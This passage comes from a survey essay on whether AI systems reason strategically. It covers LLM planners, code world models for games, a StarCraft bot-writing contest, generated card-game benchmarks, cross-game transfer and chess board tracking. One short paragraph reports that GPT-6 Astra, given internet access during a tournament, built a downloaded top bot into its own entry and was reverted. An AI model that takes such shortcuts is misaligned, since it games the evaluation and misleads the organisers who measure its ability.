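Kambhampati accepts that reasoning models plan better, but he credits the exact checker that marks their answers during reinforcement learning. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* that the checker's feedback ends up in the models' weights. The loop of proposing and checking answers has therefore moved from use to training.

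This is a fair description of the training, but accepting it means abandoning much of the 2024 position. If a model can learn from a checker during training and apply what it learned to domains it doesn't recognise, it no longer needs a checker every time it plans. Two parts of the argument still hold. Only an exact checker can guarantee that a plan is correct, and this kind of training needs problems whose answers a program can check.

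### Writing the solver instead of the plan

Many planning researchers now ask language models for programs instead of plans. *Planning in the LLM Era* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift towards using a model once to write a solver for a whole family of problems, so that people can verify the solver and then run it with little compute. For block-stacking, such a solver might put every block on the table and then build the required stacks from the bottom up. *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026) reports that language models wrote solvers for 12 of 13 standard domains, with computer-checked proofs that each solver works on every problem in its domain.

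*Natural Synthesis* (2026) applies the same idea to hardware controllers. A controller must meet its specification for every possible input, so it resembles a strategy that wins against every possible opponent. Reasoning models propose designs, and an exact checker verifies them. This approach outperformed the specialised tools for the task, and checking has become the bottleneck.

### Code world models

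For games, the program to write is a simulator. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, describe a system from Google DeepMind that learns a new game in this way:

1. The system receives the rules in plain English and records of five games played with random moves.
2. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, writes a simulator in Python. Its functions list the legal moves, apply a move, show what each player can see, and score the result.
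3. The system tests the code against the recorded games. For each recorded move, the simulator has to produce the position that actually followed.
4. If a test fails, the model sees the error and revises the code, up to 500 times.
5. To choose a move in a real game, ordinary tree search, the kind AlphaZero uses but without a trained network, runs 1,000 simulations in the finished code.

For games with hidden information, the model also writes a function that guesses the hidden facts. In a card game, this function generates a hand for the opponent consistent with everything the player has seen. The search draws a new guess for each simulation, much as Ataraxos draws arrangements of hidden pieces from its belief network.

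Lehrach and colleagues tested the system on ten two-player games, four of which they invented so that the model could not have read about them. They report that the system beat or matched Gemini 2.5 Pro playing directly in nine of the ten. The table covers the seven games that end in a win, loss or draw. The last column shows how the system did against the same search using the game's true rules.

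| Game | Wins in 200 games against Gemini 2.5 Pro | Wins by forfeit | Won / lost against search on the true rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | 200 | 200 | 7.5% / 92.5% |
| Connect Four | 200 | 3 | 48.5% / 51.5% |
| Tic-tac-toe | 5 (the rest drawn) | 0 | All drawn |
| Larger tic-tac-toe (invented) | 182 | 0 | 62.5% / 37.5% |
| Chess variant (invented) | 200 | 189 | 33.5% / 30% |
| Quadranto (invented, hidden information) | 166 | 16 | 8.5% / 5% |
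| Hand of War (invented, hidden information) | 68 | 16 | 25.5% / 66.5% |

A player who fails to give a legal move forfeits the game at once, and the players don't receive a list of legal moves. Every win over Gemini at backgammon, and nearly every win over it at the chess variant, came from its failure to supply a legal move in time. These wins show that a simulator helps a system follow the rules, but they are weak evidence about strategy. Connect Four and the larger tic-tac-toe are better evidence, because Gemini almost always played legally there and still lost nearly every game.

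The system did badly at gin rummy, which has complicated scoring. After 500 attempts, the simulator still got a quarter of the test moves wrong. The system beat Gemini by a wide margin only because Gemini forfeited at least 99% of the games. On average, the system lost by a small margin to a player that moved at random. It also lost more games of Hand of War than it won, even against the random player.

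In backgammon, the simulator predicted 99.9% of test moves correctly, but the system lost over 90% of its games to the search with the true rules. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) offers the possible explanation that accuracy on random games does not show that a simulator is good enough to play with. If a chess simulator left out the en passant capture, five games of random moves might never include one. The code could then pass every test, and the search could fail to foresee the capture in a real game. Good players reach positions that random players don't, and a search looks for moves that seem unusually good, including those that only a mistake in the code makes possible.

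Lehrach and colleagues also used some of the simulators to train specialists. In each one, a small network played ten million steps against an opponent that moved at random and learned a policy that needs no search. Overall, the policies did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro or better, but they usually lost to the search in games without hidden information. At Connect Four, the policy beat Gemini 92% of the time when it moved first and only 2% when it moved second. The experiment is still a small working example of a system that reads a game's rules and trains its own specialist.

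### Building a StarCraft player in an hour

StarSkirmish tests whether a general model can build a specialist for a much harder game. In version 0.2, from October 2026, McPheeters gave each of nine language models one hour to write a program, or *bot*, that plays StarCraft: Brood War. The game was available as a simulator, so the models only had to write the player. They started from a bot that could only gather minerals, and they also had two code libraries and the source code of three simple bots. They could play practice games and read the logs, but had no internet access.

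Each model did this five times. Each finished bot then played 18 games against each of 13 opponents, ten of which were competitive human-written bots. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average win rate, and GPT-6.1 Sol came second at just over a tenth of the cost. Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 nearly tied for third, winning between 37% and 39% of their games.

Astra won about 19 of its 270 games (7%) against the three strongest human-written bots, Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain. This shows how far a bot written in one hour is from the best specialists, but not what a model could achieve in a week. People had developed those three bots over a much longer time. The one-hour limit also favours models that work quickly, and it limits practice because a single game can be long. Models that played more practice games against strong bots generally scored higher, which suggests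 that more time would help.

In other ways, the test was easier than a real tournament. Both sides played the same faction, one of StarCraft's three, in every game, and there were only three maps, all made for two players. McPheeters says tournaments between human-written bots are significantly harder.

The StarSkirmish ranking correlated only weakly with the Artificial Analysis index, where Astra only tied for fourth among the nine models. The correlation was 0.26, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. With nine models, chance is a plausible explanation for any correlation below about 0.7, so the low figure doesn't prove that the skills are unrelated. The StarSkirmish ranking was closer to results on olympiad programming problems, so the test may measure skill at writing difficult code as much as strategy.

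LLM Skirmish (2026), an earlier contest, gives some evidence about learning from opponents. Five models wrote scripts for a simpler war game and could revise them after each of five rounds. Four of the five improved, and Claude Opus 4.5's win rate rose by 20 points between the first round and the last. Gemini 3 Pro did best in the first round, with a win rate of 70%, but averaged 15% afterwards. The organisers suspect that it filled its limited memory with old results.

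In a separate StarSkirmish tournament, where internet access was possible, Astra downloaded Stardust and built it into its own bot, according to 24tv.ua, which relays a report by Kotaku. Spectators noticed, and McPheeters restored the bot's previous version. Outside a contest, using the best available specialist would often be sensible, but it doesn't show whether a model could have built one.

### Whether self-built tools count as generality

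A language model that relies on an outside planner or simulator can arguably still count as a general strategic reasoner, because people also use tools. An engineer who calculates loads on a computer still has a general ability to design bridges. The answer depends on who adapted the tool to the problem. If engineers spend months building a simulator for one game, much of the resulting skill is theirs, whereas if a model writes the simulator from a page of rules, it has done the adaptation itself, and the whole system has handled a game that was new to it.

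The objection is that the bot that plays is still narrow. Astra's StarCraft bot cannot play chess, and Astra is no longer involved once the hour is over. If an opponent finds a weakness in the bot, the bot will keep losing the same way until someone lets Astra revise the code. Writing a strong bot also does not make Astra a strong player, just as writing a strong chess engine does not make a programmer a strong chess player.

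The objection matters if the question is whether the model itself understands strategy. It matters much less to someone who wants good decisions in a new game, as long as the model can build and repair its tools quickly enough. By that standard, current systems work across small two-player games with clear written rules but are much weaker at games as complex as StarCraft.

The tools a language model builds for itself are more limited when nobody has written down the rules and payoffs. DeepMind's system could correct its simulators because it had records of real games to test them against. A company that wants to simulate a price war has few comparable records, and its rivals may behave differently next time.

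Even complete rules don't determine what the other players will choose. A language model could probably write a working simulator of Diplomacy, since the rules fit in a booklet. The simulator would show what happens if Austria supports Italy's attack, but not whether Austria will keep its promise to do so.

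## Does skill carry over to games a system has not met?

The main views lead to different predictions about how well a system will play a game it has never met. If strategic skill comes only from practice at one game, a model that plays chess and poker well should play a newly invented card game badly until somebody trains it on that game. If general-purpose models are becoming general strategists, the better ones should play the new game well from the rules alone, much as a good bridge player picks up a new card game faster than a novice does.

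It is hard to test whether a language model's skill carries over to new games, because few games are new to it. *Cards Against Contamination* (Alrashed, Wang and Orabona, 2026) cites studies that found 25–50% of evaluation datasets in models' training text, and notes that most tests of two-player games use popular ones. Better evidence comes from games that researchers invent or generate for testing.

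### Earlier attempts at generality

In 2005 Stanford University began a regular contest in *general game playing*. Each program received the rules of an unfamiliar game in a formal language, had a short time to prepare, and then played without human help. From 2007 the leading programs relied on random playouts. Such a program plays the game to the end many times after each possible move, choosing the later moves more or less at random, and picks the move that wins most often. The contest programs reached degree 3 of generality because they could play a game new to them, but they searched each game afresh and had little skill to carry over. They were also far weaker than specialist programs at games like chess, and the original rule language could not describe dice or hidden cards.

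DeepMind's Gato (2022) took almost the opposite approach. It was a single network with 1.2 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that learned 604 tasks by imitating recorded behavior, much of it from specialist programs. With the same weights it could play Atari games, caption images and stack blocks with a robot arm, which is degree 2. Gato generally needed more training for new tasks, and its earlier training did not help with Boxing, an Atari game that DeepMind had held back from that training.

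DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (2023) reached degree 3 within one family of tasks. It trained in a generated 3D world where the rules for combining objects changed from task to task, so it had to discover them by trial and error. On tasks it had never seen, it improved over a handful of attempts, about as quickly as a person, without any change to its weights. But the new tasks came from the same generator as the training tasks, and in those with two players, the players cooperated.

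### Card games that nobody had played

*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator of two-player betting games with hidden cards. The generator picks a deck, hand sizes and a sequence of phases, which can include betting, auctions, simultaneous choices and chances to peek at cards or swap them. It rejects games that last too long, heavily favour one seat, or contain rules that almost never apply. Of 12,351 games, 2,000 passed, and the researchers chose 50 of those that differed from each other as much as possible.

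One of the 50 games uses eight cards, from ten to king in two suits, with three in each hand. The players bet, may peek at an opponent's card at the risk of paying a chip, draw another card and bet again. If either player has a pair, both choose at the same time to press, hold or bluff. In the final count, a pair of jacks adds three points to a hand and each king subtracts three. Knowing poker helps, but nobody has written a guide to this game.

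Twelve models played about 40,000 matches. They had the rulebook and a list of legal actions at each turn, but every match was a single deal and they kept no memory between matches. GPT-6 Astra came first, though its lead over GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro was within the margin of error. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024, came last by a wide margin. The ratings imply Astra would win about 1.6 chips a game from it.

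The top-ranked models may still play badly, so Shadarevian and colleagues also computed the equilibrium for 27 games small enough to solve and had ten models play against it. The best possible result against an equilibrium is to break even. The five frontier models broke even, while the three weakest lost 0.88 chips a deal. The models had no practice at any of these games, so the result is strong evidence against the claim that each small two-player game needs its own training.

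Breaking even against the equilibrium is an imperfect measure, though. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always throws rock also breaks even against it, but would lose every round to anyone who noticed. The models have a mild form of this weakness. Where the equilibrium mixes two actions, the strongest models nearly always gave the same answer when asked ten times. In these games, an ideal opponent could use this habit to win only about 0.06 chips per deal from a top model.

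Results on the 50 games also predicted results on other games well. Shadarevian and colleagues predicted the ranking for ten new games from the generator before any matches were played, and the predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.96. For ten generated card games without betting, the correlation with the original ranking was 0.83. They then built six games outside the betting generator, including a board game with hidden territory, a repeated market and a contract negotiation. Correlations with the original ranking were between 0.66 and 0.88 for individual games and 0.95 for the six combined. LMArena, a public ranking in which people vote for the better of two answers, had a lower correlation with results on the six games, at 0.72, so the original ranking seems to measure something more specific than general ability.

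These correlations are high partly because the models differ so much in strength. They are less useful for telling strong models apart. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 ranked fifth of the ten models on the original games, first on the new board game, and between sixth and eighth on the three new card games.

The weaker models made fairly basic mistakes. More than half of their deficit came from deals where they held weak hands, and the mistake that hurt their results most was calling a bet with a weak hand. Stronger models rarely did this, and differed from one another mainly in games where the best action depends on what will happen later in the deal. On the eight hardest games, the gap between the best and worst models was 1.7 times as wide as on all 50.

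Astra's strangest failure came from playing the equilibrium strategy in a game with only three cards. That strategy is to bluff with the jack nine times in thirteen. Astra worked it out, but Llama called every bluff, and Astra lost six chips each time. A person would probably stop bluffing after a few hands. The models had no memory of earlier deals, so the test can't show whether Astra would have stopped too. No people played these games, so there is also no comparison with a human beginner.

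### Ten games and 39 models

All the games in *GENSTRAT* run on one engine, and most involve cards. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses a more varied suite of ten games, but most of them are well known or close to well-known games, so the suite tests degree 2.

The ranking method finds the Elo ratings that best fit the results of 147,015 matches, giving every game the same total weight. To save money, the scheduling software runs fewer matches between two models once it is clear which is stronger. This reduced the number of matches by 62%.

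Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest overall rating, at 424, ahead of Gemini 4 Argon (361), Claude Fable 5.2 (356) and GPT-6 Astra (313). All the researchers work at Google DeepMind or at Kaggle, which Google owns, so they have an interest in the result. But the same four models remain the top four whichever of the ten games is left out. The table gives their rank in each game, out of 39 models unless otherwise stated.

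| Game | Main task | Gemini 4 Carbon | Gemini 4 Argon | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Checkmate the king | 1 | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Checkers | Capture or block every enemy piece | 1 | 11 | 3 | 2 |
| Four in a Row | Line up four tokens | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Lines of Action | Join all your pieces into one group | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Dots and Boxes | Complete more squares | 39 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
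| Dark Hex | Connect two sides without seeing enemy stones | 2 | 4 | 12 | 18 |
| Bargaining | Divide items whose value to the other side is hidden | 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Word Association (37 models) | Guide a partner with one-word clues | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Coin Game | Collect coins with a silent partner | 2 | 6 | 15 | 9 |
| Poker (28 models) | Win chips over 100 hands | – | – | – | 1 |

No model leads in every game. Carbon is first in six of its nine games but last in Dots and Boxes, where the ratings imply it has less than a 1% chance of beating Fable 5.2. Carbon wrote more than twice as many tokens per turn in that game as any other model, so the cause may be technical, such as overrunning a limit, rather than strategic.

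Two models with similar overall ratings can have different skills. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost the same rating in the suite's first release. In direct matches at checkers, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes and Lines of Action, Opus 5 won 54 games, lost 13 and drew one. Sol won all eight chess games and did better at poker and bargaining. If skill at board games were a single ability, Opus 5 should have won some of the chess games.

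The ratings also depend on the harness. When Plomecka and colleagues re-entered eight of the models with an updated harness, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 101 points, more than the gap between first and third place.

Neither study includes a game with three independent sides. In the suite's two team games, two copies of one model play two copies of another. *SocialGym* (2026), which ranked ten models over 18 competitive games, gives a reason for caution about extending two-player results to games with more players. Its overall ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with the ranking from games with five or six players, but only 0.69 with the ranking from two-player games. For matrix games, in which players choose simultaneously and a table gives the payoffs, the correlation was 0.04. The number of players may not be the cause of these differences, because most of the larger games involve secret roles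 and most of the two-player games are matrix games.

### Learning a board game from its rulebook

In the tests above, software kept track of the position for the models, but a person learning a board game has to look at the table and work through the rulebook. *LLMs as Rules Oracles* (Peper, Gandra and colleagues, 2026) introduces LudoBench, which tests this with 638 questions about pictured positions in five published games. The games range from Kingdomino, with a four-page rulebook, to Pax Renaissance, with 44 pages and about 247 separate rules.

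The questions come in three tiers. In Kingdomino, where players build a kingdom out of tiles, a perception question might ask how many crowns are in the picture, a rules question might ask how many points the kingdom scores, and a puzzle might ask which new tile would add the most points. Nine models averaged 63% on perception, 36% on rules and 8% on puzzles. Student hobbyists with the same rulebooks scored 97%, 89% and 82%. Models often did worse with the illustrated rulebook than with its text alone, even though the pictures are meant to help beginners.

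The puzzle scores are a weaker measure of planning than they seem, because they also depend on how well a model reads the picture. A model that reads each fact from a picture correctly 63% of the time would solve a puzzle that depends on three such facts only a quarter of the time, even with perfect reasoning. The newest models in the test were GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, from late 2025. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 have risen steeply since then, so the LudoBench figures probably understate what current models can do. They still show that a model can know a rule and fail to apply it to a particular position.

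### Training on one game and testing on another

The studies so far compare finished models, which differ in many ways besides their skill at games. A cleaner test of transfer is to train a model on one game and see whether it improves at another. *Strat-Reasoner* (He, Lai and colleagues, 2026) did this with Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters.

Before each move, the model writes down its own plan and its guesses about what the opponent was trying to do, expects the model to do, and will do next. Training rewards good results and guesses that match the opponent's actual notes and next move. The table shows gains over the untrained model in points out of 100. Ranges cover moving first or second and, for tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, two strengths of opponent.

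| Trained on | Gain there | Tested on | Gain there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 4 to 26 | Connect Four | 7 to 13 |
| Kuhn poker (three cards) | 20 to 23 | Leduc hold'em (six cards) | 9 to 10 |
| MiniHanabi | 22 | SimpleHanabi | 13 |

In the card games, about half of the improvement carried over to the new games. But each new game is a larger relative of the old one, so this shows transfer only between similar games. Models can also play well without this training. GPT-5 mini, which did not have it, scored 81 and 95 at Leduc hold'em, depending on who moved first, while the trained model scored 70 and 67.

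The kind of training also matters. SPIRAL, a model of the same size that learned by ordinary self-play, was no better than the untrained Qwen3-4B at Leduc hold'em or SimpleHanabi. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, offer an explanation. Self-play rewards any reasoning that wins, including tricks that are useless elsewhere, such as remembering that a king beats a queen. They therefore had GPT-4 grade the model's reasoning in its practice games, and replaced the usual training signal A, which is roughly how much better the result was than expected, with

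A · φ + 0.2 · ψ

φ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how general the reasoning is, and ψ runs from −1 to +1 and measures whether it deepened during the game. A win counts in full if it comes from listing the cases and working out their expected value, but counts for very little if it comes from a card-specific trick.

Feng and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game, and it improved at mathematics and programming. Its score on AIME, a difficult school mathematics exam, rose from 10% to 20% on the 2024 exam and from 3% to 13% on the 2025 exam. Each exam has only 30 questions, so each gain is three more correct answers and could be luck. A ten-point gain on a larger set of programming problems is less likely to be luck. Feng and colleagues did not test the model on other games, so their results support the idea that games can teach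 general reasoning, but not that skill at one game transfers to another.

Both experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones. A larger model might transfer more skill to new games because it has more general ideas to build on, or it might gain less from these simple games because it already knows what can be learned from them.

### A test that could settle the dispute

The best evidence for transfer comes from two-player games that systems played without practice. A decisive test would use unpublished games with several independent players and give models and people the same amount of practice.

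Designers could write ten games for six players, some with negotiation, and keep them private. Each model would get the rulebook and 20 practice games, which is about what a keen person might play in a month or two. It could keep notes, but nobody could retrain it or write tools for it. It would then join tables of five people who had had the same practice. Only one copy of the model would play at each table, so it couldn't rely on habits shared with other copies, as DORA did in Diplomacy.

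If one model won well over a sixth of its matches in most of the ten games, it would be hard to maintain that strategic skill has to be trained separately for each game. If it started level with the people but fell behind as they improved, models can probably apply existing skill to a new game but learn little while playing it. Epoch AI's finding that models barely improved with practice at Earthborne Rangers fits that explanation. If a model beat people at new two-player games but not at these larger ones, that would support the view that adding players changes the kind of problem. A second round in which the models could write their own simulators would show how much planning outside the model helps.

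Such a test would require many games, because the result of one six-player game is weak evidence of skill. It takes roughly 170 games to distinguish a model that wins a quarter of its games from an average player, who wins a sixth. If each game lasts two hours and the model plays with five people, that is 1,700 hours of human play for each model.

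## Can models keep track of many variables and of positions in space?

A player needs an accurate picture of the position to use strategic skill in a new game, however well that skill carries over. A position can be hard to follow because it contains many facts that affect one another, or because its meaning depends on where things are in space.

### Why many variables are hard

Suppose a position consists of yes-or-no facts, such as whether a bridge is open or a city has a wall. One fact allows two states, two facts allow four, and n facts allow 2ⁿ. Forty facts would fit on a page, but they allow about 10¹² states. At a million states a second, a program would need about 13 days to examine them all. With 60 facts, it would need over 36,000 years.

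A plan is a path through these states. In 1994, Tom Bylander proved that deciding whether such a path exists is *PSPACE-complete*, even if the planner can see everything, every action works and nobody else acts. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the problem's size, however long it takes. Most computer scientists doubt that any fast method exists for a PSPACE-complete problem. Plans can also be very long. A few lines can describe a Tower of Hanoi with 40 discs, but solving it takes about 10¹² moves.

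### How planners get around the numbers

Bylander's proof concerns the worst case, and most practical problems have some structure that makes them easier. A planner can sometimes use that structure to split a problem into parts. Suppose a delivery firm works in four cities and ten true-or-false facts describe each city. The forty facts allow 2⁴⁰ states, but if nothing in one city affects another, the firm can plan each city separately and consider only 4 × 2¹⁰ = 4,096 states. This helps less if the cities share something, such as a truck. The cities in a game of Civilization share a treasury and an army, so they are hard to plan separately.

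Planners also use *abstraction*, which means ignoring some details. A Rubik's Cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, but its eight corner pieces have only 88 million. A computer can make a table of the fewest turns needed to solve the corners from each one. The table provides a *heuristic*, a quick estimate of the distance to the goal. If the corners alone need nine turns, the whole cube needs at least nine, so a search with only five turns left can abandon that sequence of moves.

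Language models can write programs that search in this way. The *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes Fugu, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI that divides work among several language models. Two versions of Fugu and three leading models each had one attempt to write a cube solver without using an existing one. Three of the five programs solved all 300 test cubes, and the other two crashed. The best program averaged 19.7 turns, more than the 17 or 18 that most cubes need.

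Without a program, the model has to keep track of the facts itself. *SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, March 2025) found that OpenAI's o1 produced correct plans for 59% of the benchmark's planning tasks, and GPT-4o for 9%. Newer models rival dedicated planners on some problems of this kind, as the tests with hundreds of blocks showed.

### Why a layout is hard to read as text

Programs usually give a language model a chess position in FEN, a notation that lists the rows of the board from top to bottom. Letters stand for pieces, with capitals for White, and digits count empty squares. In this position, it is White's turn:

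`k3r3/8/8/8/8/8/4R3/4K3`

Black has a king in the top left corner (a8) and a rook on e8. White has a rook on e2 and a king on e1. White cannot legally move its rook to a2 to attack the black king, because only that rook shields White's own king from the rook on e8. White should capture the black rook instead.

A person looking at a board can see that the three pieces stand in one column, but a model reading the text has to work this out by counting. The black rook follows one piece and three empty squares, and the white pieces each follow four empty squares, so all three are in the fifth column. The model then has to check that the rows in between are empty and notice that a sideways move would open the column. The text lists the board row by row, so neighboring squares in a row are close together but neighboring squares in a column are a whole row apart. AlphaZero's network avoids this problem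 because its input is an 8-by-8 grid.

A list of the moves played so far is even harder to use. The model has to update the position after every move, and if it misplaces one piece, every later position will be wrong too.

### Chess from 2024 to November 2026

In 2024, Saplin, an independent researcher, had language models play against a program that chose legal moves at random. The models could ask for the board and a list of legal moves, but none of them won a game. Most of their draws came from reaching the 200-move limit.

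*LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar test on more models. Reasoning models won 45% of their games on average, while non-reasoning models won less than 1%. The non-reasoning models lost 72% of their games by failing to give a valid answer in the allowed number of attempts. OpenAI's o3 won all 30 of its games at medium reasoning effort. At low effort, it earned a rating of 758 against a chess engine, slightly above the average for players on Chess.com.

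Kolasani and colleagues also varied the information they gave two reasoning models. The table gives the models' scores against the random player, with a draw counted as half a win.

| Information available | Grok 3 Mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Board and legal moves on request | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Board in FEN instead of a diagram of symbols | 63.3% | 95.0% |
| Legal moves in every prompt | 68.3% | 93.3% |
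| Board and legal moves in every prompt | 71.7% | 96.7% |
| No list of legal moves | 36.7% | 86.7% |

Changing the notation helped o4-mini about as much as giving it the legal moves. Grok 3 Mini hardly benefited from either but did much worse without a list. Each score comes from only 30 games, so differences of ten points could easily be due to chance.

*ChessBench* (2026), an essay by Anthropic's model Claude about a leaderboard of the same name, reports a larger effect. When Claude Opus received a list of legal moves, the share of its moves that were legal rose from 8% to 73%.

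The newest models seldom need such help. ChessBenchLLM, another leaderboard, has models play each other and chess programs with known ratings, then rates the models on the scale of the chess site Lichess. On each turn, the model receives the position in FEN notation and as a text diagram, the moves so far, and its own previous reasoning, but no list of legal moves. After an illegal move it gets one more try, and a second illegal move loses the game. The table shows selected ratings from mid-November 2026, using each model's best setting.

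| Model | Rating | 95% range | Games | Legal at first try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2243 | 2038 to 2449 | 13 | 99.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2178 | 1973 to 2384 | 18 | 99.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1996 | 1895 to 2096 | 61 | 99.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1867 | 1637 to 2098 | 11 | 98.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct (2023) | 1643 | 1545 to 1741 | 118 | 99.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | −500 | −588 to −412 | 369 | 53.8% |

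Maia-1100, the engine that no model in *ChessArena* could beat, is rated 1628 on this scale, so Astra should score about 89% against it. ChessBenchLLM estimates that Carbon's rating corresponds to about 2130 in over-the-board chess, the level of a strong club player. Grandmasters are usually above 2500. The site's operator expects the models to do worse against people, who are better at finding and exploiting a systematic weakness.

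Models now rarely attempt illegal moves, but they still do so more often than human players, and a club player almost never does. If 99.5% of a model's moves are legal and its errors are independent, it will attempt at least one illegal move in about 18% of games in which it makes 40 moves.

A model's chess rating depends heavily on the test. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 1149 on the leaderboard described in *ChessBench* and 1869 on one listed in Doroshenko's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). GPT-5.5 was only 30 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro on the ChessBench leaderboard but more than 1,600 behind on ChessBenchLLM, so different scales can't explain all of the disagreement, and something in the setup must affect the two models differently.

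GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a 2023 model that does no separate reasoning, also ranks surprisingly high, above several reasoning models from 2026. OpenAI built it to continue text rather than to chat, and its training text probably included many chess games in standard notation. Its rating suggests that a familiar format can matter as much as reasoning.

Puzzles remove the need to remember a game. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) gives models 100 new positions in FEN, each with a single best move. In December 2025, the best model solved under 40%. Five human players rated 1700 to 2400 tried 20 puzzles each. The best two solved 75%, and the other three solved between 40% and 50%. The models received the whole position, so their failures came from misreading it or not calculating far enough ahead.

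### Pictures, maps and mechanisms

GameTheAI's *February 2026 Leaderboard* (2026) suggests that text is not the main obstacle, since two models did not do clearly better with pictures. It rated text and image versions of the same model separately on five games. Claude Opus 4.5 was rated 1143 with text and 1074 with images, a gap at which the text version should score about 60% against the image version. For GPT-5.2, the gap was only five points.

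The type of game also mattered. At tic-tac-toe, Gemini 3 Flash was rated 1403 with text and 1250 with images, but in a word game its image version had the highest rating of any entrant. The site is small and has few matches per model in each game, so the individual gaps are uncertain. Still, the results provide no evidence that showing these models a picture of the board solves their difficulty with layouts.

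Letting models draw their answers doesn't seem to solve the problem either. *Show, Don't Tell* (2026) introduces SpatialGen-Bench, a set of spatial tasks that models answer either in words or by producing an image. People scored 87.8%. The best model that answered in words, GPT-5.4, scored 61.0%, and the best that answered with images, GPT Image 2, scored 54.5%. These are different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of drawing. The main weakness was keeping track of how objects relate to one another when the viewpoint changes. A general needs the same skill to imagine a battlefield from the enemy's side.

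Reasoning seems to help models on maps they receive as text. In *Beyond Scaling*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested models on a two-player war game with hexagonal cells, varied terrain and hidden areas. In the turn-based version, Kimi K2 Thinking won all its matches, while Kimi K2 Instruct, which answers without long reasoning, won 14%. No people played, so the test doesn't show how the winner compares with human players.

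Sakana AI asked models to design a mechanical iris like the one in a camera, whose blades must turn together and close the opening without leaving a gap. Fugu-Ultra, the stronger version of Fugu, produced a working design, while the other models' blades left gaps or had weak links. The company judged its own system by eye and notes that results vary between attempts, so the test shows only that a model can produce such a design.

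### A missing board or a poor view of it

These failures have two common explanations. One is that language models lack a reliable internal representation of the board. The other is that they can form one, but an awkward format or lost memory interferes.

*ChessBench* supports the first explanation, mainly because the share of legal moves rose from 8% to 73%. But choosing from a list of legal moves requires no knowledge of the board. Even with such a list, Claude Opus gave an illegal move 27% of the time, so part of its problem was following instructions. *ChessBench* also concedes that the model might have known where the pieces were but failed to work out which moves were legal.

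An experiment with impossible positions also seems to support the first explanation. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes a position with a white pawn on the first row, where no white pawn can stand. Four models evaluated it as if it were real, and one rated it a certain win for White. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged the problem. This is weak evidence, though, because the chess engine Stockfish, which does keep track of the board, also gave the position a score.

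Researchers can test the explanations more directly by looking inside a model. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) summarises work on small language models trained on records of chess games. A simple calculation on such a model's internal activity can recover which piece is on which square, although the model has only seen lists of moves.

Nedungadi, Oehmcke and Luedtke (2026), in *Autoregressive Mosaics*, found something similar in eight models that had learned only from text and code. They asked the models to write code that draws a picture. The models' internal activity contained a rough layout before they began, and it tracked the drawing as the code progressed. All eight models produced better layouts in SVG, a format that describes the shapes in an image directly, than in step-by-step drawing code. The models therefore had some spatial knowledge that the step-by-step code had partly hidden.

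A model's internal board can still be unreliable in unfamiliar situations. Walker and Lyons (2026), in *Chess-World-Model*, trained small networks to reconstruct the full position after every move of a game. An answer counted only if all 64 squares and details such as castling rights were correct. Each of the largest networks was right at least 99.9% of the time on human games. On games of the same lengths made of random legal moves, accuracy fell to between 96.6% and 99.0%. When the random games continued to their natural end, which made them longer, the best network scored about 80%, and another that had scored 98.7% on the shorter games fell to 61%.

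The rules were the same in all these games, so the networks had learned to track the board but relied partly on patterns in human play and on familiar game lengths. They were far smaller than leading language models and trained only for this task, so the exact figures may not apply to those models.

Other experiments test memory by changing what information a model can keep, as the two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses did. On games that GPT-6 Astra solved with both harnesses, ARC Prize found that it used 49% fewer tokens with the provider adapter, which preserves its reasoning between moves. The model could understand the grids equally well with either harness, so its much lower score with the standard one came largely from lost memory.

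In Sakana AI's blindfold chess games, by contrast, Fugu had to keep track of the position itself. After the opening, it received only its opponent's latest move, with no board and no list of legal moves. It won all four published games without a serious mistake, including one against a version of Stockfish limited to a rating of about 2100. The company selected the games as illustrations, so they can't be used to estimate its win rate, but winning even one requires tracking the position accurately for dozens of moves.

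For chess, the evidence now favours the second explanation. A system with no usable model of the board could hardly find legal moves more than 98% of the time in new positions, or win a blindfold game. Format and memory probably account for many of the illegal moves that earlier models made, but they don't explain why models that can read a position still play weaker moves than a chess engine.

Format accounts for less of the difficulty in planning routes. *Rule-Compliant Visual Spatial Planning for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) trained a model to navigate pictured mazes with special rules. Having it first write out the maze as a text map, or list the coordinates of important places, helped only a little. A map can show where a locked door is, but at every step the model still has to account for needing the key to pass.

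## Can models hold a plan over hundreds of decisions?

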